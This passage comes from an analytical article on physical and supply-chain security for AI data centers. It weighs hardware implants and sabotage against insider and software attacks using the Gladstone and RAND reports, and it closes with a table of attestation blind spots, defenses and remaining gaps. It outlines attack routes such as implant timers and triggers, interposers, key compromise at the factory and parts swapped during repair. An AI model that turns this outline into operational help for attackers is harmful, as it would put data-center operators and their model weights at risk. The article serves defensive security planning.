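If each step again has a 50% chance of success, the overall chance doubles to 12.5%. The limit on outbound data makes no difference. An air gap and shielding can block a remote command, but a saboteur can build in a timer or a trigger that responds to an event inside the cluster.

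A saboteur also has more possible targets for an implant than a thief, who needs a wire that carries secrets. The saboteur can use a power supply or a coolant pump, and some targets are outside the servers. The Gladstone report claims that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could shut down a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. If the owner spread that $2 billion evenly over five years of use, the shutdown would waste $200 million to $400 million, at least 10,000 times what the attacker spent. The published version redacts the method, so outside engineers cannot judge whether the figure is realistic.

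The report's reasoning about repair times is easier to check. China makes most or all of the world's supply of some data center components, many of which have waiting lists of several years. The report predicts that China would delay replacements if it thought the United States was close to a decisive lead in AI. Keeping spare transformers and pumps in a guarded warehouse would shorten an outage, whether an attacker or an ordinary fault caused it.

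Sabotage can also be subtle. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs may already have dozens of failures a day, so an implant that crashes a few servers each day would be hard to distinguish from ordinary faults. Corrupting a model's answers, as Eclypsium did through a DPU, might do more damage than stopping the machine because people would keep trusting the model.

RAND's security levels address theft, and its report excludes sabotage, so a cluster that met RAND's SL5 could still be easy to disable. Thiergart and colleagues aim to prevent sabotage too, but they let each company choose its building requirements based on whether it is worried about theft alone or also about sabotage.

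### Do implants deserve priority now?

Security specialists have limited money and staff, and there is a reasonable case for spending almost none of it on implants today. A rational attacker takes the cheapest route:

cost of attack = min(insider, software, implant).

Suppose, using invented figures, that stealing a model costs $5 million through an insider, $10 million through software flaws and $100 million through an implant. If the defender makes the implant five times as expensive, the cheapest attack still costs $5 million, so the defender has spent money without gaining any protection.

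Much of the evidence supports this view. The risk from insiders was one of the few points on which RAND's experts generally agreed. Software flaws are also plentiful, and an attacker can exploit them without physical access to the server. RAND cites Google's count of about 30 previously unknown flaws a year that attackers were already using, and market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million per flaw. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone about a vulnerability that employees had reported internally but that went unfixed for months. A company in that position should fix its known flaws before buying X-ray equipment to inspect its hardware.

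The same formula supports the opposing case when applied to conditions a few years from now. If the company raises the cost of the insider and software routes to $300 million each, the implant at $100 million becomes the cheapest attack. Implants will therefore become more attractive to a state that still wants the weights as AI companies improve their ordinary security.

By then it may be too late to change the hardware, because new chip security features take years to develop. IAPS adds that building security into a data center from the start is cheaper than adding it later, which is sometimes impossible. Edouard Harris warns of dozens of sites becoming "stranded assets that can't be retrofitted". A server that arrives with an implant this year could still be in use when the company's models are far more valuable. The attacker therefore has a reason to act before the defender considers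 the threat urgent.

The two sides agree more than they appear to. RAND recommends completing one security level before investing in the next, except for companies that need to advance several levels within a few years. Those companies should start the slow measures early, alongside the basic ones. Most of today's effort can then go toward insider threats and software security, while the company writes security features into chip orders, designs shielding into new buildings and buys spare parts in advance. Inspecting every board can wait because a company can start within months.

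The remaining disagreement is about timing and cost. Someone who expects ordinary security to stay poor for another five years has little reason to pay for shielded racks now. The case is much stronger for someone who expects AI companies to close the easy attack routes by 2028, or expects a model by then that a state would spend $1 billion to steal. There is little data to support either forecast. Several researchers told Gladstone that security at frontier AI companies had improved somewhat over the previous year, but Gladstone still considered it far too weak to withstand a state.

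### Remaining risk by blind spot

The table covers the five blind spots of attestation and the firmware of unmeasured controllers. The entries on access and evidence summarize published work, but the choice of best defense is a judgment.

| Blind spot | Access the attacker needs | Public evidence | Best defense | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive implants on wires | Physical access at a factory, in transit or during a repair | Leaked NSA catalog; laboratory tests on keyboards, monitors and network cables; no public specimen from a server | Encrypted links and shielded racks | Slow wires on the board still carry unencrypted data |
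| Added parts with no identity, such as interposers | Physical access, sometimes also control of the server's software | Laboratory theft of Intel attestation keys; working implants on a BMC and a firewall | Encryption with integrity and freshness; physical inspection | Server memory lacks freshness, and nobody has tested inspection on complete GPU servers |
| Malicious logic in genuine chips | Access to the design, its software tools or the factory | Working laboratory Trojans; no confirmed case in use | Microscope comparison of sample chips with the design file | No public test on a chip as large and dense as a current GPU, and buyers lack the design file |
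| Compromise before keys are provisioned | Access to the factory, its key records or its certificate system | Documents on the theft of SIM keys; no public case with AI chips | Keys generated on the chip, and a new root secret after delivery | Some chips cannot replace their root secret, and a copied key leaves no trace on the chip |
| Parts swapped in service | Access to a repair depot, a courier or a contractor | A laboratory attack through a phone screen; thousands of possible swaps a year in a large cluster; no public case in an AI server | Guarded stocks of spares, and two people at every repair | Spares may already contain an implant on arrival |
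| Firmware of unmeasured controllers | Often only remote administrator access | Malware recovered from HP servers and from hard drives | Attestation for every controller, and limits on which memory each device can reach | No public documentation that many small controllers can attest, and signed firmware still has flaws |
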